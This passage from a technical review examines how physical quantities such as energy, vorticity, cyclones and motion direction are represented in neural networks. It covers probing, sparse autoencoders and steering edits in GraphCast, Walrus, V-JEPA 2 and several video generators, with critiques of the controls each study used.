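- The second handles the details of the flow. Its input always has the same overall strength, so information about strength can reach the decoder only through the dials. Random distortion also degrades its copy of the spectral shape.

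The two target properties were loudness, a = log E, and shape, s = log(Z/E), where E is the energy and Z the enstrophy. Multiplying the velocity field by c multiplies E and Z by c², which changes loudness but not shape. A direction counted as a shape dial if at least 70% of its combined effect on a and s was on s, and as a loudness dial if at most 20% was. Either kind of dial also had to have a strong and steady effect, survive re-encoding of the altered flow, and keep the flow realistic, with grid-like artefacts in at most 1% of frames.

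The search for the dials used no physical labels. The loudness dial was the direction whose effect came closest to rescaling the drawn flow. For the shape dial, Modgil excluded the direction that changes the output's loudness and took the main remaining direction of variation in the code. Taking the code's largest directions of variation didn't work, because loudness and shape have a correlation of −0.82 in these flows and the directions mixed them. A direction perpendicular to the loudness direction in the hidden state still changed loudness about as much as shape, so Modgil had to define independence by the effect on the output.

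Without the distortion, a probe read the shape from the second encoder's input with an R² of 0.97, and only 7% of the candidate direction's effect was on shape. With mild distortion, the R² was still 0.61, but 88% of the direction's effect was on shape. The decoder apparently relies on whichever route carries the property more reliably.

For the final test, Modgil trained five new models with distortion and three without, added three untrained networks, and tested them all on two sets of unseen flows.

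| Models | Loudness dial | Shape dial |
|---|---|---|
| With distortion | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Without distortion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Untrained | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The loudness dial therefore worked in all eight trained models. The shape dial worked in three of five, one short of the four required, so the verdict was again "partially supported". With only five models, a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 15% to 95%. One of the two failed directions was weak and produced artefacts. The other narrowly missed the realism limit, and only on the flows with matched energy. A second rule for finding the shape dial also succeeded in three models, but not the same three. Each of the five models had a working shape dial under at least one rule, though this count gives each model two chances to succeed.

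These results show that a designer can make a network's output depend on a chosen property through a chosen route. They don't show that the network finds the property unaided, since Modgil supplied the rescaling and the distortion that define the two variables. The models also reconstruct the flow they receive, so the variables control that reconstruction and not a prediction of how the fluid will move.

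### Coordinates, leaks and width

A narrow layer limits how much a network can store but doesn't determine which coordinates it uses. A pendulum's angle and angular velocity work as well as their sum and difference, and the two-unit layer in Liao and Cao's pendulum network held the state variables and not the energy. Wang and colleagues found that even an energy function and a factored coupling didn't lead to standard coordinates when the model learned them from images alone. Fixing the formula for kinetic energy in advance brought the error under reversed gravity to between 0.065 and 0.092, close to the 0.067 of a model that received the true state. Martini and colleagues used probes to identify their coordinates, which requires knowing the right variables. For an unfamiliar system, they suggest testing forecasts under new conditions or looking for simple equations in the learned coordinates.

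Information can also travel around the bottleneck. When Wang and colleagues added an unrestricted network alongside the factored force, it produced about 42% of the force and made the response to reversed gravity worse. Penalising this shortcut reduced the error from 0.43 to 0.09. In an early version of Modgil's design, the shape could be read from the dial code with an R² of 0.95, but changing the code did not affect the shape, apparently because the decoder got the shape from the other encoder.

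A single number can hold more than one variable. For example, alternating the digits of x = 0.27 and v = 0.81 gives 0.2871, from which both values can be recovered. Iten and colleagues rule this out by requiring a smooth decoder, and prove that the narrow layer then needs at least as many units as there are independent features affecting the answers. Adding noise to the layer also helps, because it destroys the later digits.

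The right width for the narrow layer is rarely known in advance. Iten and colleagues trained networks with layers of several widths on simulated quantum measurements, and the error dropped when the layer had two numbers for one quantum bit and six for two, as quantum theory requires. The width at which the error drops can overstate the number of variables when one is periodic. The angle of a clock hand is one variable, but a single number for it has to jump from 360 back to 0, so a continuous code needs two numbers. Martini and colleagues found that a layer of eight numbers still held an essentially two-dimensional pattern and gave more consistent results between runs, so a layer somewhat too wide may be safer than one too narrow.

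A compact hidden state can also leave out something important. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained a network on scenes with one ball that bounced freely and another that moved only in response to actions. Distances between hidden states correlated with changes in the first ball's position (0.40) but not the second's (−0.0008). A probe might still find the second ball, but the planner chose actions using those distances and failed. Training the network to output features of the objects' positions improved planning, but a probe that finds those positions afterwards only confirms what the researchers trained the network to represent.

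The loss in accuracy varies. Cranmer and colleagues' network predicted about as well with narrow messages as with wide ones, while Modgil's dial models reconstructed the flow with about 2.2 times the error of an autoencoder with VICReg. The loss is larger when the real system violates the model's constraints. An energy-conserving model can't slow down under friction, and when Wang and colleagues added a friction term, the model lost energy at only about half the true rate.

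## Applying the tests to large fluid and weather models

The largest physical models have no narrow layer built to hold known variables, so researchers have to look for physical quantities in the hidden states that training produced. Walrus, a model of fluid-like systems, has 1.3 billion weights, and GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, has 36.7 million. Both are general-purpose designs trained on simulations or weather records.

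Large fluid and weather models have hidden states that are laid out over space. Each GraphCast layer holds 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh covering the globe, about 21 million numbers in all. The Walrus layer that researchers have studied most closely holds 2,816 numbers for each of 1,024 patches of a two-dimensional flow. An edit therefore has to specify a location as well as a direction in activation space, and the same direction may have different effects in different places.

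A flow also has no short list of state variables to check. Its state is its velocity at every point, and people often care about patterns, such as vortices, fronts and cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) point out in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* that specialists still disagree about what counts as a coherent structure in a moving fluid.

Finally, the correct result of an edit is usually unknown, although a simulator can compute it for a pendulum. "More vorticity" could describe many different flows, and nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with a stronger hurricane. Researchers can still check whether the edited output obeys laws that hold for every flow.

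In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) describe such checks for weather forecasts. The total mass of dry air should not change over ten days, so they fit a straight line to it and report the slope in percent per day. Water and energy enter and leave the atmosphere, so they compare the forecast's trends in these with those in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They also measure geostrophic balance, in which the force from pressure differences and the deflecting force of the Earth's rotation cancel. Real winds depart from this balance somewhat, so a good forecast should do so about as much as ERA5 does. For an edited forecast, the natural comparison is the same model's unedited forecast, which may drift too.

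### Reading a weather model with its own decoder

A weather model's trained decoder turns its final hidden state into a forecast. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) also applied the decoders of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather to earlier hidden states. Different layers encode the same information along different directions, so the team first fitted a linear map and an offset for each layer to predict the final hidden state from that layer's hidden state.

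GraphCast's first hidden state gave a rough forecast even with all 16 processing layers skipped. For most variables, its error was 30% to 70% of the error from assuming the weather would stay the same. Early layers then changed the forecast over large distances, and later layers added finer detail. In GraphCast and Aurora, winds at scales above about 1,000 km were close to geostrophic balance from the first layers onward. At smaller scales, the imbalance fell by about 30% during processing.

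The first layers may not already hold a balanced atmosphere, because the balance could come from the fitted map or the decoder. The map is a linear probe whose target is the final hidden state, and the decoder was trained to produce realistic forecasts. Beylich and colleagues report no untrained baseline. Fitting the same maps to a network with random processing layers would show how much balance the decoder supplies by itself.

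### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The decoder can only show quantities that the model outputs. Sparse autoencoders can look for others, because their training uses no physical labels. MacMillan and Ouellette trained them on GraphCast's eighth layer, using hidden states from 40 years of six-hourly weather, or 2.39 billion lists of 512 numbers. For each list v, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(v − b)) and v̂ = W_dec·z + b.

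W_enc and W_dec are weight matrices and b is an offset. The list z has 4,096 entries, and TopK sets all but the 32 largest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a unit vector called a feature, so v̂ is a weighted sum of 32 features. Training makes v̂ as close as possible to v, and an extra loss term brings back features that have stopped being used. At a mesh point inside a hurricane, the sum might include a feature that appears at cyclones, with a large coefficient, and features that reflect latitude or time of day, with smaller coefficients.

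The features come without names, so researchers match them to physical quantities afterwards, for example by comparing where a feature is active with a map of known events. The usual score is F1, which is 1 if the feature is active at every cyclone point and nowhere else, and near 0 if it misses the cyclones or is active almost everywhere. MacMillan and Ouellette's best cyclone feature scored 0.48, while the best single activation scored 0.01. The method helped less for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. A single activation scored 0.30, and only one of their autoencoders did worse. They found no feature for stalled high-pressure systems, where the best score was 0.1.

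Another way to label a feature is to check which physical quantities are unusually high or low where it is active. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, did this for several ERA5 variables, then repeated it after rotating each feature's activation map around the globe by 127 different angles. Rotating the map keeps its shape and latitude but breaks its link with the weather. They kept a label only if the original map matched the variable clearly better than the rotated maps did. On data with no true matches, the procedure labelled 2.7% of features. These labels are still correlations, and convection, rising air and humidity tend to occur together, so a feature labelled with one may be tracking another.

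### Making and removing vortices in Walrus

Walrus was trained on simulations of 19 physical scenarios, including stars, plasmas, sound waves and ordinary fluids. It predicts the next frame from a series of earlier ones. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) steered it without an autoencoder. They first sorted simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other, into a group with vortices and a group with smooth, parallel flow.

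Their method has four steps:

1. Run both groups through Walrus and record the hidden state after the last of its 40 blocks, just before the decoder.
2. Standardise the numbers and average them within each group.
3. Subtract the smooth-flow average from the vortex average to get a direction Δ.
4. During a rollout, add a multiple of Δ (set by a strength α) to the hidden state at every position and every step, then restore the hidden state's original length.

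Subtracting Δ made the vortices in a simulation fade, and at the highest strength they disappeared. This alone would be weak evidence, because Walrus predicts the change from one frame to the next, so an edit that suppressed all change would also leave a smooth flow smooth. Fear and colleagues raised this objection themselves and ran the opposite test. Adding Δ to a smooth flow produced small disturbances and the beginnings of rotation at strengths of 0.1 to 0.4, and well-formed vortices at strengths of 0.4 to 0.5.

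They built two more directions the same way. A diffusion direction came from simulations in which a dye carried by the fluid spread 50 times faster than in the others, and adding it blurred the boundaries between dyed layers. A speed direction came from identical simulations sampled at different frame rates. Adding it made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex.

The directions also worked in other systems. In a simulation of two gases with shock waves, the vortex direction increased the size and number of swirls, mostly along the shock fronts, and the speed direction moved the fronts further. In a fluid heated from below, the vortex direction made convection start earlier. Surprisingly, the vortex direction also turned small moving spots into spirals in the Gray–Scott model, a simulated reaction between two chemicals that has no fluid flow.

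In the first experiments, the vortex direction Δ had a separate value for every position in the frame, so it stored where vortices tended to be in the original simulations. Subtracting this version from a smooth flow inverted the pressure map, when less vorticity should have flattened it. In the heated fluid, adding and subtracting Δ both increased convection. This would make sense if Δ encodes a particular arrangement of rolls, because reversing the rolls swaps where fluid rises and sinks without changing the amount of convection. Once Δ was averaged over all positions, adding it increased convection and subtracting it reduced convection. In shear flow, however, the averaged direction produced a smaller and less well-formed vortex, even at a higher strength. The averaged direction is better evidence for a general concept of rotation, because using the full one is closer to pasting in a pattern.

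Fear and colleagues report no tests with random directions. Such tests matter more here than for a pendulum, because shear flows at low viscosity are unstable and a small disturbance can grow into vortices by itself. Their observations fit this, since flows close to the vortex regime needed only a slight push, while flows far from it needed an edit so strong that it badly distorted the velocity and pressure maps. Similarly, the Gray–Scott system forms spirals by itself at other reaction rates, so a general disturbance might be enough to move it from one pattern to another. Liao and Cao did include random directions when they tested kinetic energy in Poseidon-B.

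**Physical laws.** Fear and colleagues judged the edited flows by eye and call their physical realism an open problem. For shear flow, though, the governing equations offer sharp tests. They appear in Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, a later study of Walrus:

∂u/∂t + ∇p − νΔu = −u·∇u and ∂s/∂t − DΔs = −u·∇s, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, s the amount of dye, ν the viscosity, D the rate at which the dye spreads, and Δ the Laplacian, which measures how a quantity differs from its surroundings. Because the dye does not appear in the equation for the velocity, changing D alone should leave the velocity and pressure unchanged. Fear and colleagues' diffusion edit enlarged the regions of low pressure and smoothed the velocity, so the direction must contain something besides the spreading of the dye, perhaps viscosity or a general smoothness.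 They computed the direction from a single pair of parameter settings, and it may include other differences between the two.

The equations also restrict how a vortex may form. In a two-dimensional flow with periodic edges and no stirring, viscosity can only reduce the total kinetic energy and the enstrophy. Vortices in such a flow form when spin already in the shear layer rolls up. If enstrophy rises while the edit is active, the edit is adding spin that the simulated fluid could not have produced. Fear and colleagues report neither total, although both can be computed from the velocity maps.

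Producing a vortex with this edit does not show that Walrus uses vorticity in its computation, because the edit comes after the last block and only the decoder still has to process it. The direction might just make the decoder draw a swirl, while the earlier blocks compute the motion of vortices from something else. The output picture becomes input at the next step, so Walrus does respond to the vortex, but it would respond in the same way to a vortex drawn into the frame.

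Fear and colleagues ask whether the edit adds a valid disturbance that then evolves naturally, changes the physics, or only alters the appearance of the output. A researcher could tell these possibilities apart by switching the edit off after a few steps and starting the ordinary simulator from the last edited frame. If the edit adds a valid disturbance, Walrus and the simulator should then agree about as well as they do on unedited flows. To test whether Walrus uses vorticity internally, the researcher would also have to edit earlier blocks.

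### Enstrophy and 22,528 features

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on an earlier block of Walrus, near the middle of the network, using 112 shear-flow simulations. The autoencoder has 22,528 features, 32 of which are active for each patch. To find features that might carry physical information, they summed each feature's activation over the whole frame and correlated the total with the flow's enstrophy over time. In their reference simulation, the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85. When they shuffled the enstrophy values, 99% of correlations stayed below 0.30.

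But about a tenth of the features also passed 0.30, so the test is poor at picking out the ones that matter. Enstrophy falls steadily in an unstirred flow, so time confounds this test, as it did in Modgil's fluid study. Shuffling doesn't control for this trend because it destroys it. Modgil's correction for the average course over time would have been stricter.

The maps of the top features were hard to interpret. Some features were active along one side of the boundary between two streams, and others in the middle of a stream. At an early time step, the top features looked very similar in two simulations with different viscosity, but they became less similar later. In a third simulation, even the top features formed no clear pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not tell whether this irregularity came from Walrus, from the autoencoder or from their choice of a single layer.

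This is compatible with the success of steering in Walrus. The difference between two group averages can combine hundreds of features, none of which tracks vorticity by itself. The two studies also examined different blocks. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald made no edits, so their results don't show which features Walrus uses.

### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. Besides cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette's features followed the daily and yearly cycles, deserts, rainforests and bands of tropical rain. Two features tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's variables. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice, but they show only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, and the input includes the time of year, so a feature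 that tracked cold polar winters would look similar.

An autoencoder fitted to an untrained GraphCast also had features with daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data contain those cycles. On visual inspection, though, the features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe.

The test of the cyclone feature multiplied its activation by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida (2021). It left unchanged the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so the autoencoder's errors did not affect the forecast. Higher factors gave stronger winds and lower central pressure, and lower factors did the opposite. The storm kept roughly to its path and weakened over land in every run except the one with the largest factor, which produced a runaway storm.

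This study tested the edited output against physical laws most thoroughly. MacMillan and Ouellette checked that pressure, temperature and height fitted together in the vertical direction and that the winds neither created nor destroyed air. They also checked the balance of forces around the eye:

g·∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f·v.

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the wind speed around it, g gravity and f a number set by the Earth's rotation. At 100 km from the eye and 27 degrees north, a wind of 30 m/s requires the surface to rise by 1.1 metres per kilometre, and a wind of 36 m/s requires 1.6 metres per kilometre. So an edit that raises the wind by a fifth must steepen the slope by about 40%. The edited forecasts kept this relation for moderate factors, and the other two errors also stayed small over a range of factors.

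The balance shows that the edited forecasts were plausible storms, but it does not show that GraphCast has a concept of a cyclone. The eight layers after the edit and the decoder may turn many different disturbances into balanced weather. MacMillan and Ouellette mention this possibility. They could have tested it with random directions, scaled to the same size at the same mesh points, but they report no such test. They also did not compute the total mass of dry air, which can drift slowly even if each step looks balanced.

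### Five autoencoders, five cyclone features

The editing studies of GraphCast rely on one trained autoencoder, and another training run could produce different features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers and compared their features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. At layer 8, the best feature's typical F1 score for cyclone position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 between runs. In one run, different features best marked the cyclone's position and best followed the pattern of low pressure around its eye.

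In the run they studied most closely, the best feature scored 0.51 for position and the next three scored 0.15 to 0.20. To measure how widely the information is spread, Liu and colleagues computed

N = 1/Σpᵢ²,

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score. N is 1 if a single feature has the whole score and 10 if ten features share it equally. It was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for storm intensity. The last figure probably says little about intensity. Their score for it rewards features whose activation is typically close to the typical intensity, even if they don't rise and fall with individual storms.

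Liu and colleagues then compared each layer's best position feature with the storm's position at the time of the input and six hours later. Up to layer 7, the features matched the present position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onward, they matched the later position better, and the pressure pattern made the same switch one layer after. This suggests that GraphCast moves the storm's position forward in time around layer 8. Like Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, the team made no edits, and they state that their results show correspondence but not that the model uses the features.

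The variation between runs is a reason for caution when planning an edit. If cyclone information is spread over several features, scaling one of them changes only part of that information, and scaling a feature from a different autoencoder would change a different part.

### Amplifying convection in seven storms

Gu and Last used MacMillan and Ouellette's layer-8 autoencoder to test whether a feature needs a physical meaning to matter for the forecast. Six features were "grid-locked": they stayed active at the same mesh points when the researchers rotated the weather map around the globe. Setting one of them to zero raised the 48-hour forecast error in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface (about 5.5 km up) by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but was tied to land had almost no effect. Many other grid-locked features mattered less.

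GraphCast's mesh points differ in how many long-range connections they have, so a feature that marks them could well be useful. But zeroing a feature that is always active creates an off-distribution hidden state, which may by itself cause the extra error. Replacing the activation with its average at each point would disturb the hidden state less and would show whether the feature's variations carry any information.

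The larger experiment concerned a known weakness of GraphCast, which underestimates how fast some cyclones intensify. Gu and Last chose seven rapidly intensifying storms and one feature each for convection and for low-level vorticity (spin near the surface). At each step of a four-day forecast, they changed the feature's activation f near the storm to

f′ = f + (α − 1)·max(f − f_normal, 0),

where f_normal is its usual activation there on days without storms. With f = 3 and f_normal = 1, a factor α of 2 gives 5 and a factor of 0 gives 1.

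With α = 0, editing the convection feature removed a median of 2.5 hectopascals of the storms' deepening, and editing the vorticity feature removed 3.0. Editing control features that are active equally often worldwide removed less than 0.1. That control is weak because the control features were only about 2% as active as the convection features inside the storms, so scaling them changed almost nothing.

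Amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in the storms' central pressure by 2% to 75%, with a median of 51%, but Gu and Last picked the best amplification factor for each storm after seeing the results. They also report a fairer version that gives each storm the factor that worked best on the other six. For comparison, they include a standard statistical correction that adds the average shortfall of the other six storms to the forecast pressure. Errors in the table are in hectopascals.

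| Storm | No edit | Convection, best factor for this storm | Convection, factor from other storms | Vorticity, factor from other storms | Statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
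| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

When the amplification factor for each storm was chosen using the other storms, amplifying convection still helped in five of the seven storms, but it made Haishen and Haiyan far too deep, and the median error was higher than with no edit. On five other storms in the Southern Hemisphere, doubling a group of three convection features reduced the error in four cases, by 5% to 70%, and increased it by 9% in the fifth. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but the right amount varies too much from storm to storm for the edit to work as a correction.

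The vorticity feature did much better. A factor of 3 worked best on the remaining six storms whichever one Gu and Last left out, and it reduced the error in all seven. Because 3 was the largest factor tested, a larger one might do better in most storms, although Haiyan's error was slightly lower at 2.5. The statistical correction had a slightly lower median error, but the vorticity edit had a lower error in three storms. All seven storms came from a group that GraphCast tends to make too weak, so any edit that deepens storms would help on average. Testing the edit on ordinary storms would show whether the feature responds to the conditions for rapid intensification or strengthens every storm.

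Gu and Last prepared five random directions with the same strength at each mesh point as the real edit. They ran these only for the group of convection features and give no figures for the results, so the vorticity edit has no comparison with random directions. They also did not test whether the edited forecasts conserve mass or keep the wind and pressure in balance. These checks matter because a model can lower the minimum pressure while producing winds that don't fit it, and because multiplying the cyclone feature by only 1.5 produced MacMillan and Ouellette's runaway storm.

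The reference pressures are also too high, because ERA5's grid is too coarse to resolve the centre of an intense cyclone. For these seven storms, ERA5's lowest pressure is more than 40 hectopascals above the best measurements. The edited GraphCast is within 2.5 hectopascals of ERA5, but both may be far from the actual storm.

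## Applying the tests to video models

Walrus and GraphCast receive velocities, wind speeds and pressures as numbers, but a video model receives only pixels and has to infer such quantities before it can use them. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) illustrates this with pairs of scenes that start in the same arrangement but with opposite velocities. Their first frames are identical, so inferring speed and direction takes at least two frames, and acceleration takes three.

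Mass is harder still, because a heavy ball and a light ball of the same size roll across a floor in the same way. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* uses videos in which all balls have the same density, so a probe can predict a ball's mass from its size alone.

Appearance is also much easier to decode than physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) probed V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting its own hidden states for missing parts of a video. Linear probes identified which of four appearances a clip had with about 98% accuracy (chance is 25%), but distinguished physically possible events from impossible ones with only about 58% accuracy (chance is 50%). The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, but when a physical label correlates with a visual detail, the label will often be easier to predict from that detail than from the physics.

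### Speed in early layers, direction in the middle

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, which learns by filling in masked pixels. They used only the encoders, which turn a clip into activations and do not output future motion. They averaged each layer's activations over the whole clip and fitted linear probes to the averages.

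One set of videos came from IntPhys, a benchmark that pairs possible events with impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes. In V-JEPA 2, probes that classified events as possible or impossible performed near chance in the early layers, reached 85–95% accuracy about a third of the way through the network, and declined towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call this band of layers the Physics Emergence Zone. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a later study of the same two model families, concluded that they represent camera motion strongly but lack robust representations of intuitive physics.

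To test exact quantities, the team simulated a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Speed could be decoded from the early layers, but direction could be decoded reliably only once the emergence zone was reached. In the 24-layer model, between layers 7 and 8, individual patches of the picture began to carry the ball's direction, and a probe fitted on one half of the picture began to work on the other half. In earlier layers, traces of direction were tied to particular places in the picture.

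A faster ball changes more pixels between frames whatever its direction, which may be why speed can be decoded from such early layers. Joseph and colleagues report no probes on raw pixels or on an untrained network, so the early layers may add little to what the input already shows.

Joseph and colleagues found acceleration readable as early as velocity and concluded that the model doesn't derive one from the other. But every accelerating ball in their clips started from rest and rolled for the same 0.67 seconds, so its average speed in metres per second was always about a third of its acceleration in metres per second squared. A probe that read only average speed would therefore score just as well on acceleration. Varying the starting speeds would separate the two quantities.

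### Counting dimensions with repeated probes

Joseph and colleagues used repeated deletion, as Jiang did, to measure how widely a quantity is spread. They counted the dimensions they had to remove before new probes failed. Each probe for the direction of motion θ had two outputs, sin θ and cos θ, so each round removed two dimensions. They stopped when R² fell below 0.1 or the average error exceeded 80 degrees (guessing gives 90). In the emergence zone, the count was about 40 to 50 for the direction of motion and about 20 for "possible or impossible". The estimate is rough. For layer 8 of the same model, the paper lists 136 dimensions for direction in its comparison of subspaces, but its editing experiment stopped after 25 probes, or 50 dimensions.

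The count measures how many times a probe can find the quantity again, not how many numbers the network needs to represent it. An angle needs only two, its sine and cosine. If one activation held sin θ exactly and thirty others held it with varying amounts of noise, several rounds of probing would succeed even though the first activation alone was enough to represent sin θ.

The circle appears in the individual units of the emergence zone. For each unit, the team fitted

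activation = β₀ + β₁·cos θ + β₂·sin θ,

which gives the direction of motion at which the unit is most active. A unit with equal positive β₁ and β₂ responds most to motion at 45 degrees. At layer 8, the units' preferred directions covered the full circle, much like direction-sensitive neurons in the visual cortex of primates. Changing only the part of the hidden state that forms this circle did not effectively change the direction that probes read.

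The team then edited many probe directions together. They replaced the part of each hidden state that the probes read with values that made every probe output 90 degrees, and left the rest unchanged. They measured the result with a separate probe fitted on other videos. Its average distance from 90 degrees was 82.9 degrees without an edit, above 50 degrees when the edit used one to five probes, and 11.9 degrees when it used 20. The main text gives an error below 0.5 degrees for an edit along all the probe directions. That figure may come from the probes used to make the edit, whose outputs are almost guaranteed to match the target.

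The judging probe read the same layer 8 activations that the team had just edited, so no later layer had to respond to the change. If that probe spreads its weight evenly over 20 copies of the direction, editing one copy moves its reading by only a twentieth of the required amount. The experiment therefore shows that dozens of dimensions must change together to change a probe's reading, but not how many must change to alter a prediction. The conference abstract accurately describes the effect as a change in "the decoded direction". V-JEPA 2 has a separate predictor that forecasts hidden states for missing parts of a clip. Running it on the edited states, and comparing its forecast with the one for a real ball rolling at 90 degrees, would test whether the predictor uses the encoded direction.

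### Does the model keep variables like a physics engine?

A physics engine, such as the program that moves objects in a video game, stores each object's velocity once and uses that value in every later calculation. Joseph and colleagues conclude that video encoders don't work this way. Their evidence is that direction takes up many dimensions and can be read from patches all over the picture, and that acceleration is available early. They also found that the probes worked better with speed and direction than with the horizontal and vertical parts of velocity.

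Their most direct argument is about whether the model judges possibility from a stored direction of motion. If it did, they reasoned, probes for possibility and direction should use overlapping parts of the hidden state. The overlap was 7–13%, no more than random subspaces of the same size would have.

This doesn't rule out that the model reuses direction to judge whether a clip is possible. A ball in a possible clip can roll left or right, so direction by itself doesn't predict the label. A change, such as a sudden reversal, makes a clip impossible. A linear probe for possibility would then put no weight on the stored direction even if the model computed its answer from it, just as the best linear probe for a spring's energy puts no weight on position or velocity. The number of dimensions doesn't show whether the model reuses direction either, because redundant copies increase it.

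The team's strongest evidence about mechanism comes from blocking attention. In the emergence zone, some attention heads combine information mainly from nearby patches and moments. When the team blocked attention to very close patches and frames there, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy at telling possible from impossible events fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at naming objects in still images barely changed (33.7% to 33.1%). The model clearly needs local comparisons to make motion readable, whatever form the result takes.

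### Probing three video generators

Video generators offer a better chance to test whether a model uses a variable, because a researcher can measure motion in the output video. The October 2026 study *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* examined three generators that anyone can download (Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0). It simulated 200 videos for each of three scenarios: a rolling ball, two colliding balls, and a ball thrown through the air under varying gravity. The team added noise to each video, ran one denoising step, and fitted linear probes to the generator's activations.

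A generator divides a clip into small blocks of space and time and keeps a hidden state, called a token, for each. One set of probes averaged over all tokens. Another averaged over only the 1–2% of tokens around the ball, which were found using the ball's true position from the simulator. The table gives R² for the ball's tokens when signal and noise are equally strong, with R² for all tokens in brackets.

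| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (0.78) | 0.98 (0.74) | 0.91 (0.64) |
| Rolling direction, one component | 0.99 (0.85) | 0.99 (0.80) | 0.87 (0.53) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (0.13) | 0.90 (0.23) | 0.61 (0.17) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (0.61) | 0.92 (0.65) | 0.83 (0.71) |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 (0.82) | 0.76 (0.90) | 0.58 (0.64) |
| Angle between two balls' paths | 0.54 (0.33) | 0.33 (0.06) | 0.03 (−0.04) |

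The team concludes that the generators gather information from many frames and store it in the object's tokens. The best evidence is for gravity, which a probe recovered from the ball's tokens at a single moment with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 from the compressed video itself.

Choosing tokens by the ball's true position may account for part of this. If activations carry any information about their token's position in the picture, the ball's path can be decoded from the chosen tokens, and gravity can be computed from the path. In these videos, differences in gravity change the ball's final height by up to 0.68 metres, and differences in launch speed change it by up to 0.64 metres. Final height alone would therefore predict gravity with an R² of about 0.5. The team tested for this kind of leak by choosing tokens along a mirror image of the path, away from the ball. Direction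 was still partly decodable there, and the team acknowledges that the tracking may leak information. Decoding from the same tokens in an untrained generator would measure the leak, but the study doesn't include that baseline.

The probes worked better on new scenes than their raw R² indicated. When applied unchanged to a new floor, camera angle, object shape or number of balls, they had a median R² of 0.16, but their predictions had a median correlation of 0.90 with the true values. After the team corrected the predictions' scale and offset using ten videos, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan, 0.91 for CogVideoX and 0.30 for Open-Sora.

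The result of comparing activations with the input also depends on how the researcher reads the input. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes could distinguish possible from impossible videos inside smaller generators, with an average accuracy of 81% in the best one. Probes on the compressed video that the generators receive were at chance, so the paper concluded that the generator constructs the signal. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) took the compressed video from Wan 2.1 and computed the absolute change from frame to frame in each region. A linear probe on these changes picked the impossible video out of a matched pair 78% of the time. The information was therefore in the input, but in a form that linear probes could not read directly. The generator may still make it much easier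 to read, since the same kind of probe reached only 62% on single videos.

### Making a left-rolling ball roll right

To test whether the generators use the direction of motion that the probe reads, the October 2026 team edited them while they generated videos of a rolling ball. The team selected 52 random seeds (starting points) from which the unedited model made the ball roll left. During the first quarter of denoising, when the picture is still mostly noise, they rotated the hidden state of every token about a quarter of the way towards the probe's "right" direction. An image-recognition program then tracked the ball and labelled its path as left, right or unclassifiable.

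| Share of left-rolling clips | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolled right after the edit | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Rolled right when only the prompt asked for it | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Rolled right after the reversed edit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Still rolled left after the reversed edit | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The reversed edit, which pushed towards the left at the same strength, never produced a right-rolling ball, so the flips depend on the sign of the edit and aren't just an effect of disturbing the generator. In CogVideoX and Open-Sora, the rightward edit also flipped far more clips than the prompt did. In Wan, the 15-point gap is about eight clips and could be partly due to chance.

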